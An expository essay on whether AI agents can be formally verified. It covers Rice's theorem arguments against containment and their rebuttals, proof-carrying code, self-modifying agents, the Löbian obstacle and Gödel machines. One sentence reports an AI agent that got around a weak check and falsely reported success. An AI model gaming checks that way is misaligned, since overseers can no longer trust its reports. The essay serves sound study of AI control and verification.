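The same thing happens with time. Suppose a verifier V answers questions of the form "does this program output 1?", and we stop it after t steps. The following program defeats V in the same way that K defeated A, by contradicting its answer:

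```
program D_t:
    me = the text of this program
    run V on me for at most t steps
    if V answered "yes":  output 0
    otherwise:            output 1
```

V never gives the right answer about D_t, and D_t takes only slightly longer to run than V, because it must also reconstruct its own text and count V's steps.

Anyone with slightly more than t steps can therefore run D_t and see what it does. V could do so too if its limit were raised to t′, but it would then fail on D_t′.

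Conversely, a verifier V can correctly handle any program that finishes well within t steps. V first runs the program and, if the program finishes in time, reports its output. Such a V fails only on programs that run for about t steps or more, which is long enough to run V.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used the same idea in 1965 to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which says that programs can solve more problems when given more time. In its usual form, the theorem covers any time limit t(n), for inputs of length n, that a machine can compute quickly enough to time itself. For each such limit, some problem can be solved in time proportional to t(n) log t(n), but not in time that grows more slowly than t(n).

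The proof is the diagonal argument with a time limit. The hard problem is to run a given program on its own text for t(n) steps and give the opposite of its answer. Suppose a faster program solved this problem. If we padded its text with enough meaningless comments, it would finish on that text within the time limit, so it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. The factor log t(n) accounts for the extra time needed to run an arbitrary program while counting its steps.

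Running a program shows only what it does on one input. A program that takes 300 bits of input has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, so a verifier can't try them all even if each run takes a millionth of a second. This difficulty doesn't involve self-reference, and it is one reason why being finite doesn't by itself make real AI systems easy to verify.

### Löb's theorem with a limit

The Löb machine L halts because F proves, by Löb's theorem, that it does. To limit its search too, let L_k output 1 if it finds an F-proof of at most k symbols that L_k outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. As with L, a record of the run can't serve as this proof, so one might expect L_k to output 0.

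For large k, however, L_k outputs 1. This follows from a theorem that Critch (2019) published in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, after a first version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let □ₘA mean "A has an F-proof of at most m symbols", and let p(k) be a sentence that depends on a number k. If, for some k₁,

F ⊢ for all k > k₁, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

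then, for some k₂,

F ⊢ for all k > k₂, p(k).

Let E(m) be the number of symbols needed in F to prove that a given proof of m symbols exists. For every constant c, the limit f(k) must eventually exceed any constant multiple of E(c log k).

The logarithm comes from adapting the proof of Löb's theorem, which uses a program P that searches for a proof of "if P halts, then φ". Here, each k has its own program P_k, with its own limit, which searches for a proof of "if P_k succeeds, then p(k)". F proves this sentence for all large k in one general argument of fixed length. The proof for a particular k only adds the digits of k, so its length is proportional to log k, and P_k finds it. F must also verify that such a proof exists, which takes about E(c log k) symbols. If all this fits within f(k), the original argument still works.

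For L_k, p(k) is "L_k outputs 1" and f(k) = k. If E(m) is m², for instance, then for k = 1,000,000 the logarithm is about 20 and its square is 400, far below a million. (This ignores the constants, which could be large.)

Critch's main application is to programs that read each other's text before playing a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that this strange behaviour does not depend on infinite computing resources. Others had predicted the result, but he had been suspicious because he had never seen a satisfactory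 proof.

It is still unknown how large k has to be. Löb's theorem turns a proof of Prov(φ) → φ into a proof of φ, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the second proof can be than the first. For a specific system, someone would also have to show that the condition on f holds in the form that Critch's theorem requires. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to check many results about such programs, but some of those results still depend on an open question about proof lengths.

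### When does the cost matter?

When time and proof length are limited, the result shows that verification takes extra work, not that it is impossible. For a single run, the extra work is small if the verifier has more time than the program. If a program will run for months and the verifier has an hour, the verifier needs a general argument, which can be short, like the one for the machine that only moves right.

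Proofs of finite consistency probably have to be much longer in a weaker system. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that F has no polynomial-length proofs that F + Con(F) is free of contradictions up to length n. F can prove this by checking every possible proof up to that length, but the length of F's own proof then grows exponentially with n. A proof of the conjecture may be a long way off because it would show that P ≠ NP, as Pudlák notes for a related conjecture. P ≠ NP means that some problems are not easy to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

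Not every stronger system would require such long proofs, because the length depends on which axiom we add. PA has polynomial-length proofs of finite consistency for PA with an added "slow" consistency statement, which is weaker than Con(PA) but still unprovable in PA. Pavel Hrubeš also showed that we can add to a suitable system a true sentence it cannot prove, and the original system will still have polynomial-length proofs of the extended system's finite consistency.

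*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes what conjectures of this kind would mean for someone who trusts only a weak system and wants to know whether it is worth looking for a contradiction in PA. If the conjectures are true, any proof we could show her in that system would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. She could read a proof of a million symbols and still not know whether PA has a contradiction that long.

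## Does the construction show that AI agents cannot be formally verified?

The construction does not show that AI agents cannot be formally verified, and neither do the related theorems that people have cited to argue for it. Z shows that a consistent F leaves at least one program unsettled, and the undecidability of the halting problem means that no program settles every case. But the claim that nobody can verify an advanced AI agent is about one particular agent, whose designers can choose how to build it. Each argument from the theorems to this claim needs an extra step, which either fails or relies on an assumption that designers can avoid.

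### Rice's theorem

Most of these arguments use a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A program's behaviour is what it does on each input: the output it returns, or the fact that it runs forever. A property of behaviour is one that two programs share whenever they behave alike. "Never outputs 1" is a property of behaviour. "Has fewer than 100 lines" isn't, because a longer program can behave in the same way. Rice's theorem says:

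If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

To prove it, let E be a program that loops forever on every input. Let S be a program that has the property if E lacks it, and lacks it if E has it. For any machine M, we can write this program:

```
program B_M, on input y:
    run M on a blank tape
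    run S on y and return its output
```

If M halts, B_M behaves like S. If M never halts, B_M never gets past its first line, so it behaves like E. An algorithm that could decide whether B_M has the property could therefore decide whether M halts, and no algorithm can do that for every M.

Many of the programs B_M are easy to settle. If M is the machine that only moves right, a short proof shows that B_M behaves like E. If M is the two-state machine that halts on its sixth step, B_M behaves like S.

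It doesn't make sense to call the safety of a single agent undecidable. The question has one correct answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" decides it, though we may not know which. To verify a single agent, we need a proof that it is safe, and Rice's theorem doesn't tell us whether one exists.

### A program that causes harm if a machine halts

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Containing it would require a control program that lets a program R run on input D if and only if this won't harm humans. The control program would have to determine whether R does harm on D, and they prove that no algorithm can do this in every case, using the following program:

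```
program HaltHarm, on input (T, I):
    run machine T on input I
    harm humans
```

They assume that running T is harmless in itself. HaltHarm then does harm if and only if T halts on I, so predicting harm would solve the halting problem. This is the proof of Rice's theorem with a harmful program as S.

After the paper attracted press attention, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response accepts the theorem but points out that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Roman Yampolskiy, a sceptic about controlling advanced AI, also notes in *On Controllability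 of AI* (2020) that the proof only covers arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate every Turing machine, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one operation that harms humans.

HaltHarm brings undecidability closer to a single agent, because it is one fixed program and no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will do harm. But whether it is safe on *all* inputs is a single question, and the answer is no, since some machines halt at once.

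The assumption also doesn't make an agent's safety hard to prove. Suppose a laboratory robot runs any program its users give it, but its software unlocks the freezer of dangerous samples only when a supervisor has turned a key. The robot can simulate every Turing machine, and it has a harmful operation. We can prove that it never unlocks the freezer without the key by examining only the few lines that control the lock and showing that the users' programs can't change or bypass them.

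CSER responds to this assumption by saying that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. That would work, but it is stricter than necessary. Current AI agents write and run code as part of their work, and designers can allow this if the code can reach harmful operations only through a check like the one on the freezer.

A program that predicts harm doesn't have to simulate the agent in isolation, although Alfonseca and colleagues also say that it does. A proof can cover an endless run without following it, as it does for the machine that only moves right. Their definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires, because the control program must allow *every* harmless run. If it may block some harmless runs, the theorem no longer applies, and the simplest such program blocks everything. They conclude that in practice we must accept a small rate of error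 in judging whether a machine is harmful, but these errors can all be on the side of caution. A verifier can abstain whenever it has no proof that a program is harmless, and so never certify a harmful one.

They say formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, for example in train scheduling. They consider it useless for a superintelligence that is supposed to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This may turn out to be right, but it is a prediction about which systems will be useful, and it doesn't follow from the halting problem.

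In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) similarly use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. The laboratory robot is expressive enough to run any program, but we can still predict that the freezer stays locked.

### Requiring a proof

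Programmers already use checkers that reject some good programs. In the online discussion *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, someone argued that one AI could learn little from reading another's source code. A reply pointed to languages such as Coq (now Rocq), in which every program that passes the type checker halts. The checker in effect looks for a proof that the program is well-typed, and halting follows from that. Pérez-Acle's result about certificates implies that no such checker can accept every program that always halts. A programmer whose program fails the check has to rewrite it.

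*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes making this kind of check compulsory for powerful AI. It builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Under that scheme, a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The paper proposes hardware that runs only programs that pass this check. An AI that nobody trusts could write both the program and the proof, because the checker would reject a wrong proof. People would have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the proof. One existing checker for ZFC proofs has only 300 lines of Python.

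Rice's theorem is no obstacle to this plan, because a program without a proof doesn't run. If somebody submitted Z with the specification "never halts", a checker for F-proofs would never accept it, although Z meets the specification. This is no great loss, since Z has no practical use.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a sentence has a proof if it is true in every model of the axioms. They conclude that, since computers have only finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it.

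The completeness theorem alone doesn't show that AI agents cannot be formally verified, as Z illustrates. F has no proof that Z never halts, so by the theorem there is a model of F in which Z halts. But Z halts there only after a nonstandard number of steps, and no attacker can make that happen on a real computer.

For a computer with finitely many states, the conclusion is correct for a simpler reason. We could list every state it can reach, and the list would either include one that violates the property or prove that none does. However, a computer with a million bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so, as with Z_n, every proof may be too long to write down. Failing to find a proof of safety therefore doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

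### Agents that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and conclude that safety should come from an AI's architecture. They propose that designers start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that provably have the property, without testing arbitrary programs for it.

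Their main example is halting. An ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, one could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and check each output with a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. It takes less computation to run the judge during use and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. The system then always satisfies the judge, no matter what the network computes. They say that defining the judge is the difficult part.

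This guarantee can fail when an agent runs the network in a loop. A language model produces text piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends it, so developers stop it after a fixed number of steps. But an agent that calls the model repeatedly may still run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter that forces the agent to stop. They also suggest a reward that shrinks over time, but unlike the counter, this guarantees halting only if the agent maximises the reward.

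They claim that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable. This is true if there are only finitely many possible inputs, as in their example, but not in general. For any machine M, consider a program that, on input n, runs M for n steps and outputs 1 if M has halted by then, and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, and it outputs 1 on some input if and only if M halts. So even among programs that always halt, no algorithm can decide which ones ever output 1.

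This problem disappears if inputs have a fixed length, but there may still be too many to check. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the task is then decidable but intractable, and that an agent that halts may still be misaligned.

### Can finite systems escape the problem?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers that considering only finite, halting systems just moves the difficulty elsewhere. He grants that exhaustive search can verify any fixed finite system. But an AGI that modifies itself might become many different finite systems, and he argues that a guarantee has to cover all of them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true of every finite structure.

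A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with some relations between them, such as "comes directly after". The theorem is about first-order sentences, which combine these relations using words like "and", "not" and "for every object". For any machine M, we can write a sentence φ_M that describes a complete halting run, in which M starts in the right configuration, each configuration follows from the one before it, and M halts. A finite structure in which φ_M is true contains a record of such a run, so such a structure exists if and only if M halts. The negation of φ_M is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if M never halts. If an algorithm could list all the sentences true in every finite structure, we could run it alongside M. Eventually either M would halt or the negation of φ_M would appear on the list, and we would know whether M halts.

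Again, this theorem is about all sentences at once. For the machine that only moves right, the negation of φ_M is true in every finite structure, and we can prove it easily. The designers of an agent need to prove only one sentence, for instance that no version of the agent, whatever its size, performs a forbidden operation. A proof by induction can cover infinitely many sizes. Also, an agent that rewrites itself on fixed hardware remains the same finite system in the relevant sense, because its program is part of the computer's memory and rewriting it only takes the computer from one state to another. The agent would have to acquire new hardware to go beyond the original system.

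Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even one finite system can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take a very long time. Unless all such problems have fast solutions, no method can check every specification quickly. This is a more serious difficulty for real systems, but it applies to the worst case, and designers can choose specifications and programs that are easier to check.

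His general result for fixed systems is that no verifier of AGI can be infallible, complete and fast at once, where a complete verifier certifies every safe system. A verifier that sometimes abstains is not complete, but it may still certify the one agent we care about. He adds, citing Gödel, that some agents are safe even though F cannot prove it. Pérez-Acle's program q, which searches for a certificate of its own safety, is such an agent if the certificates are F-proofs. But we cannot infer from this whether F can prove the safety of an agent built for another purpose.

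### Agents that modify themselves

For self-modification, Gumbau Mezquita considers an algorithm Φ that takes the text of any program and returns the text of its next version. Fix a safety property, and suppose that:

- the behaviour of the next version depends only on the behaviour of the current one;
- the program that always loops counts as unsafe, and so does its next version;
- at least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

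He proves that no algorithm can then tell, for every program, whether it and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. Rice's theorem applies because the first condition makes this agreement a property of a program's behaviour, and because the looping program has the property while the safe program with the unsafe next version lacks it.

His own example is a counterexample to his inference that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether its next version will be. In the example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and its next version loops on every input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right. No algorithm can tell here whether the *current* version is safe, but his inference assumes that we already know this.

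For other choices of Φ, his conclusion is correct. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 on input 0. Its next version returns 0 on input 0 if the current version halts on input 1, and otherwise loops forever. Even if we know that the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide in general whether it halts on input 1, so no algorithm can predict in general whether the next version will be safe.

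Gumbau Mezquita then concludes, more strongly, that an algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, in which case it is no longer general. But some systems meet his conditions, never stop changing, and are provably safe forever. Call a program safe if it answers every input and never answers 0, and let Φ add 2 to each odd answer and replace each even answer with 0. Φ turns the program that always answers 2, which is safe, into one that always answers 0, which is not. But if we start with the program that always answers 1, its successors answer 3, 5, 7 and so on. Each version behaves differently from the last, and induction proves that all of them are safe.

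Designers can also restrict how a system changes, for instance by starting each new version only after an outside checker has accepted a proof that it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and objects that the system has to wait during each check. The checks do slow the system down, but the old version can remain in use if nobody finds a proof for the new one.

He also proves that any verifier that looks at only finitely many of a system's answers can be fooled, because for any finite set of tests, some system behaves well on those tests and badly on everything else. This is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. He then extends the result to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs one by one. The extension doesn't follow, because a verifier can read the program's text instead, and a finite proof about the text can cover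 all inputs.

### Three different obstacles

The arguments against verification often run together three separate problems:

| Obstacle | What it concerns | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | one algorithm for all programs | Rice's theorem | abstain on programs without a proof |
| Independence | one statement and one system F | "Z never halts" | use a stronger system or change the program |
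| Practical difficulty | one agent in the real world | a precise definition of harm | narrower specifications, better models, cheaper proofs |

Kleene's argument from the halting problem connects undecidability and independence, but they are different problems for any particular agent. Rice's theorem doesn't show that the agent's safety is independent of F. Even if F has a short proof that the agent meets its safety specification, the specification may leave out something important.

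### Can an agent's safety be independent of ZFC?

If ZFC is consistent, we can easily build a safe agent whose safety ZFC cannot prove. The agent runs the 215-state contradiction searcher and does something harmful only if the searcher halts. The searcher never halts, so the agent is safe.

Nobody would build this agent for an ordinary purpose. It would be more interesting to know whether ZFC leaves open the safety of any agent that people built without trying to produce an independent statement. Alfonseca and colleagues give no example of such an agent. Gumbau Mezquita infers from Gödel's theorem that unprovable safety properties exist, but does not name a natural one. A borderline case would be an agent that a mathematician asks to look for a contradiction in ZFC and to email all her colleagues if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the agent will never send the email.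 The independence comes from the task rather than from anything special about AI.

If we fix the amount of memory and describe the surroundings by finitely many states, the system can reach only finitely many states, and a proof in F can cover them one by one. So if a computer can check whether any given state is safe, F proves either that the system always stays safe or that it can become unsafe. Independence can arise only if we let the run, the memory or the set of inputs grow without limit, as programmers often do for convenience.

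If an agent's safety turned out to be equivalent to Con(ZFC), this might not matter much in practice. Anyone who uses ZFC to prove that systems are safe already assumes that ZFC is consistent, and could add Con(ZFC) as an axiom. As with Antihydra, failing to find a proof is not evidence that a statement is independent.

### What people and AI systems have verified

Verified software is in everyday use. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists cryptography, compilers and operating-system kernels as areas where provably correct programs already ship. The seL4 microkernel is a well-known example. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that people had needed a "gargantuan effort" to produce such systems, and hoped that AI would soon make this routine.

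As of late 2026, AI agents can do much of the proving. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes an agent that proved all 217 lemmas in RustBelt, a set of proofs that standard libraries of the programming language Rust are safe. The proof checker rejects incorrect proofs, so the only difficulty is finding a correct one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents rewrote parts of existing programs to make them faster and produced machine-checked proofs that the new versions were correct.

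Proofs about neural networks can also cover infinitely many inputs. For example, suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1, computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and outputs a + b. We need only two cases to prove that the output is never greater than 1. If x is at least 0, the output is x, and if x is negative, the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Each unit of this kind is either at zero or active, so a network with 300 of them could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, though many may never occur. Melo and colleagues point to a method that checks these cases instead of individual inputs.

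Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful verified systems will mostly not be neural networks, because language models look too messy inside to verify. They suggest using networks to discover algorithms, then extracting them as ordinary code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the algorithm from the network as a Python program. His group then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. He calls this a toy example. Nobody can yet specify what a language model should do as simply and completely as we can specify addition.

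### Writing the specification

Proofs that are easy to produce help only if people can state precisely what to prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct, but some defects remained. One component of an encryption system designed to resist quantum computers worked for only one choice of parameters. A routine for deriving keys contained a transposition, yet passed every check. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

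People therefore still have to review the theorem statements. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes a program that learns a simple type of machine by asking questions about it. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote many of the later proofs and Lean checked them, but the researchers still had to check that the theorems expressed the properties they wanted.

This is much harder if the property is "does not harm humans". Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with simpler goals, such as proving that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. Such a proof would be valuable, but an intruder who tricked an employee into revealing a password could still get in, because the intruder would then have valid credentials.

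To prove something about the physical world, we also need an accurate model of it. Andrew Dickson (2024) illustrates this in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* with the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had used a verification tool to rule out certain bugs in the software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely or that a defective transistor would not make the computer fail. According to an analysis he cites, software and programming errors account for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

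Verification is harder still in biology, where some advocates hope for machines that make DNA but provably cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson argues that to predict the harm a new virus could do, we would have to simulate its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Even with a perfect model, we would need detailed measurements of the body to start the simulation. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise says that proving such a machine safe would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The talk supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

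A commenter on Dickson's post objected that advocates had proposed the narrower goal of a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This does not require simulating a human body, since the machine only has to compare each order with a list. Such a proof could be quite feasible, but it would not cover a dangerous virus missing from the list.

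## What can an agent that reasons by proof establish about itself and its successors?

An agent that acts only on F-proofs can check any proof its successor shows it. But if F is consistent, the agent generally can't prove in advance that a successor that also acts only on F-proofs will always act safely. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They were studying "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern can repeat.

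### A robot that builds a robot

Suppose two robots look after a water tank that must never overflow. For each action a, let Safe(a) be the sentence "the tank does not overflow if a robot does a". When somebody asks Robot 2 to do a, it searches for an F-proof of Safe(a) and does a only if it finds one. Robot 1 follows the same rule, so before it builds Robot 2 it needs an F-proof that Robot 2 will never do anything unsafe.

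By analysing Robot 2's text, F can prove for every a:

Robot 2 does a → Prov(Safe(a)).

But Robot 1 needs

Robot 2 does a → Safe(a).

To get from the first line to the second, F would have to prove Prov(Safe(a)) → Safe(a) for every a. By Löb's theorem, F would then prove Safe(a) for every a, including the action "open the inlet and leave it open", which floods the tank.

Robot 1 might try to prove the weaker claim that Robot 2 will refuse to flood the tank. F proves that flooding is unsafe, so F can prove that flooding is safe only if F is inconsistent. When somebody asks for a flood, Robot 2 therefore in effect searches for a contradiction in F and opens the valve if it finds one. If F is consistent, it can't prove that this search will fail, so it can't prove that the valve will stay shut.

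If F is sound, it proves only truths, so whatever Robot 2 does is safe. People can make this argument, and presumably relied on it when they built Robot 1, but F can't carry it out.

The obstacle is weaker if Robot 2 gives up after checking all proofs of up to n symbols. For systems such as PA and ZF, Pudlák's method for proving finite consistency also shows that every line of those proofs is true. Robot 1 can then approve Robot 2 within F, though the proof may be very long.

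Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, find the same obstacle for agents that compare expected utilities. Their agent has a safe default, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. It follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the alternative is at least as good as the default. The agent could approve a successor of the same design if it could assume that the theorems of its proof system are true, but this argument fails when that system is ZFC. Fallenstein and Soares grant that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect self-improving agents to use it on their successors' source code when they need very high confidence.

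### Keeping the old checker

The obstacle arises when an agent has to approve a successor's whole way of reasoning, so designers can avoid it by leaving the proof checker in place. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. It could require a proof that the new version won't overwrite the file before the next replacement, and check that the code for replacements, including the proof checker, is unchanged. Engineers then need to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the theorems of its formal system, F, are true. They can do this in a system stronger than F.

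*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests another restriction, which is to let the successor think but not act. In the tank example, Robot 2 would send its proofs to Robot 1, which would check each one and then have its own F-proof that the action is safe. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean that it may not change some parts of its source code.

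The theorem prover Milawa lets users replace its entire proof checker if they prove that every sentence provable with the new checker is already provable with the old one. This condition is only about which sentences have proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't block the proof. The new checker can be much faster, but it can't be used to prove anything new.

This is enough for many purposes. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion *seeking collaborators* considers the obstacle important for AI that improves itself to the point of superintelligence, but would prefer that research on less ambitious systems assume a "fixed meta level", because the obstacle makes the problem considerably harder.

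### Sequences of systems

If the successor uses a weaker system than its builder, the builder can prove that the successor's theorems are true. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with added axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

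Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, though the limit need not matter in practice. Designers could start with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, which takes only a few more digits to write down. The usual assumption behind such systems, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, implies they are all consistent. But each successor still has to reason in a weaker system than its builder.

Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence of sound systems that avoids the countdown. Each system proves that the next one is right whenever it proves that a computer-checkable condition holds at every time t. One such condition is that the AI does not destroy the world up to time t. An agent can therefore justify any number of rewrites, as long as its goal is for such a condition to hold at every time.

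### Parametric polymorphism

With parametric polymorphism, another of Fallenstein's ideas, every agent in the chain can use the same system. We add to PA a new symbol κ, which stands for some whole number, without saying which. For every property φ we also add the axiom

κ > 0 ∧ Prov(φ(κ)) → φ(κ − 1).

Here Prov refers to proofs in the new system itself, which we can call PA_κ. By the axiom, whatever PA_κ proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the conclusion is about κ − 1 rather than κ.

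If PA's axioms are true, the theorems of PA_κ are true whichever number κ stands for. We can show this by induction:

1. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because they apply only when κ > 0.
2. Suppose all the theorems are true when κ is n. Then whatever PA_κ proves about κ is true of n, so the new axioms, and hence all the theorems, are also true when κ is n + 1.

The robots now act only on PA_κ-proofs that the tank won't overflow during the next κ steps. Robot 1 can prove that the tank is safe during the one step it needs to build Robot 2. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, Robot 2 acts only when it has a proof that the tank is safe for κ steps. By the axiom, the tank is then safe for κ − 1 steps, and adding the step spent building Robot 2 gives κ safe steps. Robot 1 can therefore approve Robot 2, and Robot 2 can approve a Robot 3 in the same way.

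The robots prove only that the tank is safe for κ steps. Because the argument works for every value of κ, we can conclude from outside their proof system that the tank never overflows.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version of this, which they call model polymorphism, in HOL4. HOL stands for higher-order logic and, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), refers to a popular family of proof assistants based on type theory. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein worked.) In their version, the number t plays the role of κ. It counts nested inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Consider a version v of the operating system, and suppose HOL proves the following for every t:

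If there are t such cardinals, v and the versions that replace it are safe for t updates.

Fallenstein and Kumar's software then produces a proof that, for every t, if there are t + 1 such cardinals, v really is safe for t updates. Trusting HOL's proofs requires one extra cardinal, but handing over to v uses one update, so v has to be safe for one update fewer. The two changes cancel, so v can use the same argument about its own replacement.

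To conclude that the first version is safe for any number of updates, we must assume that nested inaccessible cardinals exist in every finite number. This follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, which is a much stronger assumption than the existence of a single inaccessible cardinal. Someone who doubts that such large sets exist therefore has little reason to trust the first version. Fallenstein and Kumar left the construction of an actual self-modifying system for later work.

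### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares use a simple example to show what can go wrong if an agent is allowed to trust its successors' reasoning. An agent's only goal is for a certain button to be pressed at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything as it is, and it reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step I will either press it, or have a proof that it will get pressed even if I wait again.
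3. Either way, the button will get pressed.
4. So I can wait.

The agent waits, and at the next step it is in the same situation and reasons in the same way, so the button is never pressed. This is the procrastination paradox. If F proved that whatever F proves is true, the agent could carry out this reasoning in F. (Such an F is inconsistent, so it would also prove anything else.)

An agent that uses ZFC can't justify step 3, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox, and warn that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Paul Christiano and colleagues had tried to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs, but their system has almost the same problem.

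A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares the agent's reasoning to an induction without a base case, in which each step implies the next but no first step is proved. If the chain of successors has to end, or the first agent sets a deadline, some agent will press the button.

Parametric polymorphism passes this test. Suppose the agent looks for a PA_κ-proof that the button will be pressed within κ steps even if the agent waits. The reasoning works when κ is greater than 0, but when κ is 0, waiting misses the deadline. PA_κ can't rule this case out, so the agent finds no proof and presses the button. The same case was harmless for the tank, because keeping it from overflowing for zero steps requires no action.

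### Changing the logic

Dan Willard's weak systems prove their own consistency because the statement "this system is consistent" is one of their axioms. Willard's achievement was to show that adding this axiom doesn't make the systems inconsistent. An agent that used such a system to approve a copy of itself would have no independent evidence that the system is reliable.

Such an agent would also find it difficult to reason about programs, because Willard's systems can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. If we code texts as numbers, the code for two joined texts is about as large as the product of their codes, so the agent couldn't rely on the general fact that any two texts can be joined. That fact is basic to reasoning about programs and proofs. To approve Robot 2, the agent would need to know that Robot 2's conclusions about safety are true. In stronger systems, we can derive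 this from consistency for statements of the form "this never happens", but the derivation uses arithmetic that Willard's systems lack.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds a related problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science. Some of these logics let an agent know, for every sentence A, that if it knows A, then A is true. Once the logic can also express sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows everything, including contradictions. The usual logic of belief assumes only that beliefs are consistent, but the agent still ends up believing everything. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this problem.

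### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that can rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the change is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, its goal and what its designers assume about its surroundings. The machine makes a change when it finds a proof that

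the expected utility of switching to the new program now is greater than that of continuing to search.

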